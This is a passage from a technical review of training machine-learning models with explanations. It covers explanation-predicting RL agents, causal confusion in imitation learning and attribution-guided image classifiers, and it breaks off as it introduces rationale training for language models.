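Without an explanation, gradient descent started from zero splits the weight evenly. The correct explanation removes the rules that fit for the wrong reason and leaves the right one. If the explanation is wrong and removes the right rule, the mistake does not show up in the training error or in a held-out test from the same source. More examples cannot correct it, because the right rule is no longer in the hypothesis class.

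In practice, most methods use an explanation as a penalty on the model rather than a strict rule. If the unwanted feature is informative in training, the penalty may reduce the model's reliance on it without removing it. In the earlier example, y = ax + s·r + noise with s = 1, a penalty of λ times the squared weight on r leaves that weight at 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the weight is one half, the compromise that was best for values of s between 0 and 1. Removing r completely takes a very large penalty and raises the training error from 1 to 2. When r and x coincide in training, even a slight penalty on r moves all the weight to x without reducing accuracy. A slight penalty on x would move all of it to r just as easily, so wrong explanations are most dangerous when the labels do least to determine which feature the model should use.

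A neural network's output can be insensitive to r around every training example and still depend heavily on r elsewhere, much like the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. A penalty computed on the training examples would be zero for such a network, even with a correct explanation. Linear models don't have this problem, because a weight of zero on r means that the output does not depend on r for any input.

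## Experiments with agents trained to predict explanations

A network trained to predict explanations does so through an extra output, with no penalty on how it uses its inputs. Training this output won't necessarily change the main one, because the network could use separate features for each. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does. Their agents learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earned a reward.

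### Finding the odd one out

The agent is in a room with four objects and has to choose the one that is unique in some respect. For example, one object might be green and the other three purple. The objects form pairs in every other respect, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent has to compare all four to find the odd one. It gets a reward of 1 for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one. The objects vary in colour, texture, position and either shape (in the 2D version of the task) or size (in the 3D version). The 3D version is harder because the agent has a limited first-person view and often has to compare objects from memory.

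The agent's network has an image encoder followed by a memory, which keeps track of what has happened in the episode. One output reads the memory and selects actions. Another reads the same memory and generates an explanation word by word. Leaving aside some minor terms, training minimises

reinforcement-learning loss + β · explanation loss

where the explanation loss measures how poorly the predicted words match the explanation supplied by the environment, and β is a small weight (0.033 in the basic tasks). Since both outputs depend on the same memory, reducing the explanation loss changes what the memory represents. The agent never receives an explanation as input, so it doesn't need one after training.

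A program generated two kinds of explanation from templates. Property explanations describe the object next to the agent, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". Reward explanations follow a choice and give the reason for its outcome, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". After a wrong choice, they list the features the chosen object shares with others.

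Agents with both kinds of explanation chose correctly 91.3% of the time in 2D and 92.7% in 3D. Agents without explanations scored 61.9% and 29.5%, and guessing would give 25%. The 2D agents without explanations learned the task when the odd feature was position, partly learned it for colour, and hardly learned it for shape or texture. This matches the preference for easy features in image classifiers. When Lampinen and colleagues restricted the task to shape and texture, agents without explanations made some progress on both. The easy features therefore seem to have kept the agents from learning the hard ones.

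These scores come from the same kind of episodes the agents were trained on, so they show that explanations helped the agents learn the task. They provide little evidence of how the agents would cope with a distribution shift.

### Confounded features

Another experiment did include a shift between training and testing. In training, the target object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the reward which of the three mattered. One group of agents had no explanations, and each of the others learned to predict explanations that mentioned only one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

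| Feature | Choices following it, without explanations | Choices following it, after explanations of that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The rewards were the same for every group, so the explanations must account for the difference. This is the study's clearest evidence that predicting explanations can affect generalisation outside the training distribution. It also shows that information in the extra output can influence the agent's behaviour.

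However, none of the three features was the correct one. The agents followed whichever feature the designers had chosen to explain, and presumably would have followed a misleading one just as readily. The confounding was also limited to uniqueness. Particular colours, shapes and textures still occurred in many combinations across episodes, which gave the agents a chance to learn them as separate properties. Features that never varied independently would probably be harder to separate, even with a name for each.

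### The magic wand

In the most ambitious task, the agent had to find the relevant dimension by experiment. Each episode had four trials, and the same dimension (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward in all of them, but the agent could not observe which. In each of the first three trials, it could use a "magic wand" once to change the colour, shape or texture of an object beside it. If it made an object unique in colour, chose that object and received a reward, it could infer that colour was the relevant dimension. In the fourth trial it had no wand, and one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture. A correct choice there earned 10 points, compared with 1 in the earlier trials, so it was worth using those trials to gather information.

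At the easy levels, all the objects started out the same, and the agent only had to change one and then choose it. At the hard levels, the features came in pairs. Changing a red object to blue, for example, made it match the two blue ones and left its former partner as the only red object. The agent then had to choose that partner, which it had not changed.

Agents with explanations succeeded 96.9% of the time at the easy levels and 90.5% at the hard ones. Agents without them stayed at about 24% in both cases.

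The explanations in this task named the relevant dimension, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The agent never received these words as input, so it still had to discover the dimension by using the wand. During training, it had to predict the dimension's name from what it had changed and whether it had earned a reward. It needed to make the same inference in the final trial, so predicting the explanations trained that skill directly. At the hard levels, the agent learned nothing without reward explanations, even when it was trained with property explanations.

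### Which explanations help

Lampinen and colleagues ran several controls to find out why the explanations worked. One tested whether predicting any structured text improves the network, as other extra tasks sometimes do. It used explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms, and these had no benefit.

A second control used explanations that were true of the current room but unrelated to what the agent was doing. In the basic 2D task, agents with these explanations learned slowly but eventually did about as well as those with normal explanations. In the wand task, they learned nothing. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that explanations should respond to the agent's behaviour. But part of the effect may simply come from a noisier training signal, because the agent can't accurately predict the description of a randomly chosen object.

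Giving agents explanations as inputs did not help either. Agents that received explanations as inputs and also had to predict them did worse than agents that only predicted them, probably because they could copy the input text without learning anything about the objects.

The amount of extra training signal does not explain why explanations helped. All the agents in the main 2D experiments also learned to reconstruct the image they saw, which provides far more information per step than a short sentence. Agents trained without explanations still failed on the harder features, and removing the reconstruction task made little difference to agents trained with them. In another control, the agents spent half their episodes on a simpler task in which they received a word such as "red" and had to choose the matching object. This taught them about the same properties, but they did not learn the odd-one-out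 task any faster.

### Learning the cause or being told it

The experiments used only two to five training runs (seeds) per condition, but the main differences are 29 to 73 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 8 points. The control results are less certain because several controls, including the one with the simpler task, had only two runs.

A bigger limitation is that the explanations were always true, appeared at the right moment, and named the feature the designers wanted the agent to use. Lampinen and colleagues tested completely random explanations but not the mostly correct ones that human annotators would probably provide. All the tasks were also variations on finding a unique object, which suits explanation unusually well because one word identifies the relevant dimension.

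In the confounding experiment, the explanations specified which feature to encode, so the agents did not discover which one was the cause. The wand task comes closer to causal learning, since the agent learns a procedure for finding the relevant dimension in a new episode. But the task has only one unknown, with three possible values, and the training text supplied the answer each time. The agent learns much less than the full causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

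It is also unclear whether language matters. Lampinen and colleagues expect that other prediction targets could serve the same purpose if they highlighted the same features of the task. Their agents started with no language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences, whereas a person can learn from a single explanation. For these agents, "the dimension is shape" may have been little more than a label for one of three categories.

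### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Reinforcement learning partly protects an agent from relying on the wrong feature, because the agent loses reward when the feature misleads it during training. Imitation learning lacks this protection. In behavioural cloning, its simplest form, a network learns to predict an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations and does not act until training is over.

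de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a network that learns to drive from video. If the dashboard is visible, the video includes a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from this light, although the light is an effect of braking. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it has no reason to start braking when a pedestrian appears. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to watch the road and drives better, even though it has less information.

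The light is an anti-causal feature in the sense used earlier. Imitation is special because deployment itself creates the shift. Past actions leave traces in what the agent sees. In the demonstrations, those traces come from an expert who acted for good reasons, but once the imitator is in control, they come from its own actions.

de Haan and colleagues tested this in two standard control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the games it appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with this information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or failed completely. In the game Pong, the network with the number on screen predicted held-out expert actions more accurately but earned less reward when it played.

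They also cite results from an earlier driving-simulator study by Wang and colleagues. A network given the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs.

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy with two stages. First, they train one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the input variables, with the subset itself as an additional input. With n variables there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a hypothesis about which variables cause the expert's actions. Then they test different subsets in the environment and use the total reward of each episode to estimate how much each variable helps. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions.

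In the two control tasks, trying subsets in the environment identified the correct variables within tens of episodes. However, the method needs inputs that separate the causes from the other variables. When de Haan and colleagues changed one control task so that each input mixed several variables, the reward fell. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that they tested the method only in cases where they had added the misleading feature themselves. That paper addresses a more specific problem, imitators that repeat the previous action, and its own method needs no access to the environment during training.

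Other methods get the missing information from people, as explanation-based learning does. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking to guide what the network attends to. *CIVIL* (2025) lets demonstrators mark relevant objects and describe what matters. In its example, a robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl, so it may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl.

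The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several instances in current robotics, including robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. According to its review, each instance has needed its own fix or expensive repeated queries to an expert, and no fix made for one instance has been shown to work on another. It also notes that some researchers blame a general mismatch between training and test data rather than causal confusion.

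### Learning to experiment by watching

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent could learn about causes through imitation. Demonstrations can include someone else's experiments, and an imitator could learn the general strategy of experimenting first and then using the results. An imitator could do this even though imitation can lead to causal confusion and passive observation alone often cannot determine the causal structure.

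To test this, they created an environment with five variables, A to E, linked by a new random causal graph in each episode. The agent could first make five interventions, each setting one variable to a high or low value, and observe the effects. It was then told to make a particular variable as large as possible. The training data came from an expert that intervened on every variable in turn and then took the best action. In all the training graphs, D had no direct or indirect influence on E. In the test graphs, D was either the strongest influence on E or lay on the path from the strongest influence to E.

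The imitators earned close to the maximum reward on the test graphs. They had inferred from their own interventions that D affected E, although this was never true in training. Their choices matched the expert's more closely than simple strategies did, such as repeating the intervention that had produced the highest value or choosing the variable most correlated with the target. In a version where a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, the agents also experimented on the right ones when the cue marked a combination they had never seen.

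The agents' success depended on two conditions. They had to be able to intervene at test time, and did much worse when they could only watch the variables change. The training data also had to be varied. Generalisation was strong with 1,277 different graph structures in training, weaker with 428 and poor with 195. The imitators in de Haan and colleagues' study had neither advantage, since they learned from skilled performance of one fixed task and had no phase for experiments. Lampinen and colleagues caution that passive learning is generally less effective than active learning, and that their graphs were small and had no feedback loops.

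The five-variable agents learned to experiment without explanations, so explanations are not necessary for that. Explanations became important when Lampinen and colleagues returned to the magic wand task. The agents saw only pixels and imitated an expert that used the wand correctly, yet they still learned and generalised much better if they also predicted explanations. The confounding result also held for imitators, which followed the explained feature almost perfectly in the test.

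The same study tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a text version of the wand task. The prompt contained four complete examples in which the relevant dimension was always one of two, such as colour or shape, and in the test it was the third, such as texture. The model generalised to the new dimension only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Here the explanations did work as inputs, probably because the model already understood the words. The result was somewhat fragile. The researchers had selected the best of ten prompts for each condition, and performance with texture as the new dimension fell sharply when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer.

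### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Four recent agent studies use explanations in training. They help show which explanations are useful and how best to train on them, though none includes a test with deliberately confounded features.

*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the odd-one-out experiments. Its agents explore small grid worlds without knowing the goal or the rules, and learn to predict a five-line text that gives the agent's position, the goal, the next subgoal, whether the last action helped, and what the agent is carrying. Across 60 tasks with ten runs each, this improved results on all the medium tasks and 40% of the hard ones, but the hardest remained unsolved. These results again measure only learning, because the agents were not tested under a shift.

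When Nasir and colleagues kept only the lines about the goal and subgoal, the benefit disappeared on the tasks they examined. The lines about position and the last action were enough on their own. These results fit the idea that a prediction target helps when it makes the agent track something it needs in order to act. They fit less well with the idea that explanations help by conveying the point of the task, because the goal lines do that most directly.

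*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to train robots with explanatory text. The text described the plan, the next movement and the location of objects. In the variants below, the robot did not write any of this text when acting.

| Use of the text in training | Change in success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Learn to predict the text first, then learn actions | +5.4% |
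| Receive the text as input in some examples, without predicting it | +2.9% |
| Learn to predict text and actions in parallel, on separate examples | +1.9% |
| Receive meaningless filler of similar length | −3.8% |

Parallel training is the variant most like the extra output in *Tell me why!*, and it achieved little. Chen and colleagues suspect that the network learned the two tasks with largely separate parameters, so what it learned from the text didn't affect its actions. They got better results in simulation by having the network predict the text and then the action in the same example, and leaving out the text in some examples. This policy succeeded about 90% of the time without writing any text at test, about as often as a policy that always wrote out its reasoning. In tests on real robots, which included unfamiliar objects, learning the text first worked better than this mixed training,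 and both beat ordinary training. Writing out the reasoning worked best but was about three times slower.

Explanations can also change the reward. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) had a language model read each completed episode and identify which earlier events led to the outcome. They then moved the reward to those events, so an agent that gathered wood early got credit for the tool it made much later. In a survival game with all rewards delayed to the end, this method scored roughly twice as high as the best competing method in the longest episodes. The agent never learned to predict the explanations, and the aim was faster learning rather than robustness to shifts.

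The most direct recent evidence on new conditions comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. They trained language models to carry out tasks such as online shopping and simulated housework. At each step of an expert demonstration, the model tried some actions of its own and observed the results. It then wrote an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and learned to produce this explanation followed by the action. A second method dropped the explanations and trained the model to predict what would happen after each action. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the household tasks, the success rates were:

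| Training | Familiar tasks | Out-of-domain tasks | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80.5% | 63.3% | −17.2 |
| Imitation and explanations | 85.2% | 72.7% | −12.5 |
| Imitation and predicting results | 85.9% | 78.1% | −7.8 |

Explanations improved out-of-domain scores over imitation in all nine combinations of model and benchmark that Zhang and colleagues tested, by between 0.7 and 9.4 points. But they did not always shrink the shift gap. For a 3-billion-parameter model on the same household tasks, the gap grew from −3.9 to −8.6 points because explanations helped more on familiar tasks than on new ones. Predicting results did about as well as explanations overall, scoring higher in three of the nine combinations, lower in five and the same in one. It is a substitute for explanations here, unlike the image reconstruction in *Tell me why!*, perhaps because it teaches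 the model what its actions cause.

Explanations helped only when the model had seen the results of alternative actions. When it explained the expert's actions without trying any others, training on those explanations reduced success from 47.3% to 25.0% on the shopping task and from 80.5% to 74.2% on the household tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to invented facts in the explanations.

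## Experiments that show image classifiers where to look

An agent that learns to predict explanations can still base its decisions on any part of its input. Research on image classifiers has mostly used a more direct method, in which a person marks part of each image and training discourages the network from responding to the wrong part. In terms of the theory above, the marks constrain which hypotheses the network can learn.

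### Penalising the wrong reasons

The basic method comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, so that Aₙd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

Σₙ loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ Σₙ Σ_d [ Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₖ(xₙ) ]²

plus a standard term that keeps the network's weights small. Here pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, and the derivative measures how strongly the outputs respond to a small change in one pixel. The derivatives for all the pixels together form a simple attribution map, the input gradient. The penalty grows with the network's sensitivity to the marked pixels and ignores the rest.

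Suppose an image has two pixels, both with value 1, one in a digit and the other in an irrelevant corner. A logistic classifier with a weight of 0.2 on the digit pixel and 2 on the corner pixel gives the right class a probability of 0.9. A classifier with weights of 2.2 and 0 gives the same probability, so the ordinary loss is 0.105 for both. If someone has marked the corner as irrelevant, the classifier that relies on it receives a penalty of λ × (2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9))² = 2.56λ, and the other receives none.

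Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner of each image. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the penalty was used with the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

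Ross and colleagues also tested confounded features, using tiny colour images that could be classified equally well by checking whether the four corner pixels had the same colour or whether the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the other rule instead. This required marking about 1,000 images (5% of the data), or only 50 if every training batch included marked images. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But marking only the corners forced the network to learn the harder rule, which lowered accuracy when there were few images.

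### Rough boxes around objects

Marking individual pixels is slow, so Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023), tested whether bounding boxes would be enough. Their preferred loss rewards the network for increasing

(positive attribution inside the box) / (positive attribution in the whole image)

A box nearly always includes some background. This loss lets the network concentrate on any part of the box, whereas an alternative loss encourages it to spread attribution evenly across the whole box. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results got worse with the alternative loss but hardly changed with the preferred one.

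They tested the boxes under a distribution shift using Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every training image shows a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, so bird and background are confounded. The test images pair both kinds of bird with both backgrounds, and waterbirds on land are the hardest group for the network. Only 1% of the training images had boxes.

| Training | Accuracy on waterbirds on land | Overall accuracy |
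|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Boxes, even attribution | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Boxes, preferred loss | 56.1% | 71.2% |

Rao and colleagues then had the network classify the background instead, so the relevant region was outside the box. Guidance raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.6% to 62.8%. As in the odd-one-out experiments, the explanation moved the model towards whichever feature the designers chose. The effect was limited, though. The guided network's 56.1% on the original task is not far above guessing between two classes, so it probably still relied heavily on the background.

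Without a distribution shift, better focus usually reduced accuracy somewhat. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, boxes on 25 images raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.3 points. Some models improved on both measures. A small loss is expected because the background is still informative in these test images.

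### Copying another network's explanations

If a network without the shortcut already exists, its attribution maps can replace human marks. In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher, usually by reproducing its answers. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, trained students to reproduce the teacher's attribution maps. For a teacher's map T and a student's map S, they minimised

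‖T − S‖₁ / √(‖T‖₁ · ‖S‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values, and averaged this over several image resolutions. The best maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes the score for one class and distributes it backwards through the network, layer by layer, according to how much each input contributed.

Bassi and colleagues planted a shortcut in all of the student's training images by giving each digit its own colour in their version of Colored MNIST. The teacher had learned from randomly coloured digits. When each test digit had another digit's colour, ERM scored 0.2% and the student trained with LRP maps scored 98.3%. An LRP map scores each colour channel of each pixel separately, so it can distinguish colour from shape, which a marked region cannot do.

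In another test, the network had to classify objects that had always appeared in front of the same kind of scene during training. The teacher saw these images with random noise in place of the scene, while the student saw the originals.

| Training | Same scenes as in training | New scenes | Scenes swapped between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| Gradient penalty, background marked | 29.1% | 12.7% | 11.5% |
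| Copying the teacher's answers | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| Copying the teacher's LRP maps | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

Students that copied LRP maps had the smallest shift gap, but those that copied only the teacher's answers achieved about four fifths of the improvement over ERM on new scenes. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a teacher without the shortcut. The students that copied maps in these two tests also received a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer, so the maps were not their only source of help. In a third test, where dogs wore ties that indicated their breed, the difference between copying maps and copying answers was smaller still. After the ties were swapped, students scored 77.2% with LRP maps and 75.2% with answers alone, compared with 62.4% for ERM.

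The gradient penalty did badly here even though Bassi and colleagues tuned it on images without the shortcut. Its low score on familiar scenes suggests that it disrupted learning in general.

### Flat at every training image, steep in between

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) develops the earlier objection that a gradient penalty acts only near the training images, so the shortcut may survive elsewhere.

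For example, suppose a shortcut pixel r is either 0 or 1 in every training image and contributes 3r² − 2r³ to the network's output. The slope of this function is 6r − 6r², which is zero at both r = 0 and r = 1, so the gradient penalty is zero on every training image. Yet changing the pixel from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, because the slope is positive between those values, where training never measures it.

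A smoother function would limit the problem. If the slope can change by at most c per unit of r, a function with zero slope at r = 0 and r = 1 can rise by at most c/4 between them. Keeping the shortcut's effect to 0.1 therefore requires c to be at most 0.4. However, the usual ways of smoothing a network, such as penalising large weights, also limit how sharply it can respond to the features it needs.

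Heo and colleagues proved a related result for Gaussian processes, which are flexible statistical models in which a prior controls how smooth the fitted function is. Even if the slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut still changes the output by at least an amount that depends on how quickly the prior allows functions to vary. This amount is small only if the function is very smooth. They confirmed the pattern in a small neural network with two inputs, one of them irrelevant. Its decision boundary did not vary with the irrelevant input near each training point but curved with it overall, unless they added strong smoothing.

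Their remedy is to change the irrelevant region during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer. The loss becomes

loss(f(x), y) + λ · max loss(f(x + ε·m), y)

where m is 1 in the irrelevant region and 0 elsewhere, and the maximum is over all changes ε up to a chosen size. In the one-pixel example, changing r from 0 to 1 would expose the dependence immediately. Heo and colleagues prove that this kind of training limits the shortcut's effect without extra smoothing, and that the limit gets tighter as the training covers more of the possible changes.

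The most damaging change is hard to find when the irrelevant region is large. The paper illustrates this with a linear model in which D irrelevant features each reveal the answer exactly, while one relevant feature reveals it with noise of variance 1/K. Training with random changes to the irrelevant features gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). For K = 10, that weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.09 with 100.

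Heo and colleagues therefore also combined the two methods. Their Decoy MNIST was harder than the original because the decoy filled half the image and could swap sides with the digit. The other two datasets in the table contain shortcuts that nobody added deliberately. In one, the shortcut is the nutrient solution behind photographed leaves, and in the other it is the coloured patches in about half of the harmless skin images. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group of images it classifies least accurately.

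| Training | Decoy MNIST, average accuracy | Leaf disease, worst-group accuracy | Skin cancer, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty also weakened the response to the digit, while a method based on changes left some response to the decoy. This may be why combining the two worked much better than using either alone.

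Heo and colleagues had no leaf photographs from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the backgrounds of ordinary test images with a constant colour. This tests reliance on the background but not performance in a field. On the skin images, the combined method raised accuracy on harmless spots without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%, which could make it less suitable for cancer screening.

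### Better generalisation without better maps

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence against its starting assumption that guidance improves a network's accuracy under distribution shift by making the network look in the right place.

Viviano and colleagues created correlations in sets of real X-rays by choosing which patients to include. In one dataset, 90% of the training images with pneumonia came from one X-ray view (front-to-back or back-to-front), and the test set reversed this. The researchers compared several ways of using boxes that marked the signs of pneumonia. They also measured how well each network's attribution maps matched the boxes, dividing the area that the map and the boxes shared by the total area they covered.

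| Training | AUC after the reversal | Overlap with the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Gradient penalty on the contrast between classes | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Shuffling the pixels outside the boxes | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Matching internal features of shuffled and full images | 0.68 | 0.08 |

The network with the best maps did no better than guessing, while the one with the highest AUC had slightly worse maps than ERM. In a second dataset, where an enlarged heart was correlated with the hospital, two methods improved both AUC and overlap, but shuffling gave the highest AUC (0.77, against 0.70 for ERM) without consistently improving the maps. Across all the X-ray training runs, overlap and AUC were not positively correlated, but they were in a synthetic dataset where the shortcut was a small object in a corner.

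One possible reason is that a shortcut in an X-ray may not be confined to one part of the image. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of a chest X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital, so a mark around the lungs still encloses many of the same cues. Viviano and colleagues also warn that their datasets were small and the shifts large. When they introduced no artificial correlation, guidance helped little and sometimes reduced performance. Matching internal features, the best method when the correlation was reversed, lowered the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.60.

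In visual question answering, a model answers questions about images. Several methods had improved accuracy by using human marks showing where to look, but Shrestha and colleagues found that the gains persisted when the marks were random. The extra training term therefore seemed to help for some other reason.

Ying, Hase and Bansal used random marks as a control for their own method in *VisFIS* (2022). VisFIS trains a model to answer correctly from the marked objects alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unmarked objects, and to produce attribution maps that agree with the marks. They created a shift by dividing existing questions unevenly according to their first few words. On computer-generated scenes, accuracy under the shift was 36.8% without marks, 43.8% with human marks and 33.3% with random ones. The pattern was the same on two datasets of photographs, where human marks raised accuracy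 by 2 to 3 points. So the information in human marks can help, although most of the earlier methods did not beat unguided training in the same tests.

Even here, average agreement between maps and marks was a poor guide to accuracy. On the generated scenes, the VisFIS maps agreed less with the human marks than the unguided model's maps did (a rank correlation of 0.23 against 0.29). Ying and colleagues found that agreement predicted accuracy only when the map was faithful, meaning it reflected what the model used. Among the most faithful maps, the chance of a correct answer rose from roughly 12.5% at the lowest agreement to 90% at the highest, while among the least faithful it hardly changed.

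They also tested whether scores for "right reasons", such as how little an answer changes when unmarked objects change, could predict performance under the shift. Accuracy on familiar questions alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy under the shift, and adding the scores gave 0.85. A developer with only familiar data would therefore learn little from these scores about how the model will generalise.

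### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to keep the labels and the penalty from conflicting directly, or to reduce the need for human marks. Tao and Shokri (2025) argue in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that the two parts of the loss can push the network's weights in opposite directions, so their method alternates between two steps, one for each part. The first step trains the whole network on the labels. The second gives the network a copy of the image with everything outside the marked region removed, and adjusts a single added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of the copy. The marks identify a sufficient reason for the label, such as the beak that distinguishes two species of blue bird.

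In one test, they trained networks on 100 simple drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round heads, then tested them on bare triangles and circles. Average accuracy over 30 networks was 81.3% with the new method, 62.3% with labels alone and 60.6% with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The gradient penalty rarely beat labels alone in any of the experiments. The new method was also the most accurate when they planted coloured or plain squares as shortcuts. With 1,000 drawings, its lead over labels alone shrank to 7 percentage points, and it disappeared when 90% of those drawings belonged to one class.

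Tao and Shokri estimate that a label costs 1.2 cents and a box 3.6 cents. If an image with a box also needs a label, it costs four times as much as an image with only a label. Their method reduced the number of images required by a factor of 3 to 10, so adding boxes would not always save money.

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) replaces the marks with labels for the shortcut. It trains one network to recognise the object and another to recognise the shortcut, such as the background, and penalises overlap between their attribution maps. On a version of Waterbirds with varying proportions of each combination of bird and background, the best variant scored 87.5% on the worst group, compared with 23.7% for ERM. But competing methods that also balanced the groups or environments during training scored between 84% and 86%, so balancing probably accounts for most of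 the gain. The lead was larger on the hardest version of Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of dogs against different backgrounds. There, eX2L scored 66.3% on the worst group and the best competitor scored 55.4%, though both figures varied by about 9 points between runs.

These shifts were again artificial, but *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests its method, ALIGN, on natural ones. ALIGN doesn't need people to mark the relevant regions of each image. Instead, a second network, the masker, learns to select a region that makes the classifier confident in the right answer while the rest of the image does not. The classifier then learns to produce attribution maps that match this region.

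Hong and colleagues trained classifiers on each of four photograph collections in turn and tested them on the other three. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in eight of the twelve combinations, but it did worse than ERM in the other four. Its average accuracy over all twelve was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ERM. The benefit varied with the training collection, ranging from a gain of 6 points with LabelMe to a loss of 3 with SUN09.

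Hong and colleagues also ran a control similar to the random marks in visual question answering. They replaced the learned region with each pixel's brightness, which has no particular connection to the object. On familiar images from eight sources, brightness improved accuracy over no guidance in four cases, and the learned region did so in six. On one collection, the two scored 86.90% and 86.91%. Some of ALIGN's gain may therefore come from adding a constraint on the maps, whatever its content.

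### When nobody has found the shortcut

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the shortcut or already knew about it, so they could mark it, label it or remove it from the teacher's images. The experiments can show that a network is able to ignore a feature that someone has identified. But a hospital may not know that its X-rays contain a shortcut until the system fails elsewhere. Tao and Shokri also point out that if people know about a shortcut and can mark it, removing it from the training images may be simpler than penalising the network for using it.

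Marking the relevant parts of an image requires less knowledge than marking the irrelevant parts. A radiologist can outline a diseased area without knowing what else in the image predicts the diagnosis, but the outline excludes only the shortcuts that lie outside it.

Researchers must also choose λ, the strength of the penalty. They usually try several values and keep the one that performs best on held-out data. If those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours a penalty too weak to remove it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about the same size. They found that this worked on their data, and that a much larger λ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

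"Right for the Right Reasons" also proposed a way to look for unknown shortcuts. The method trains a network, marks the pixels it relied on most as irrelevant, trains another network, and repeats. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy, but later networks sometimes returned to the decoy. The training labels can't show which network to keep, so an expert still has to compare the pixels each one relies on.

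ALIGN automates the marking but does not avoid this problem. Its masker learns from the confidence of a classifier that has already trained on the labels. If that classifier has learned a shortcut, the region that makes it most confident may well contain the shortcut, which the next round of training would then reinforce.

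## Experiments that train language models on rationales

A written explanation can name the feature that matters, even when marking part of an image could not distinguish that feature from a shortcut. Language models suit this kind of explanation because they can learn to write rationales in the same way that they learn to write answers. Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one task after it has learned from a large body of text.

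### Three training formats

One common task gives the model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first. Suppose the first describes children waving at a camera and the second states that children are present. The model can learn to write any of these:

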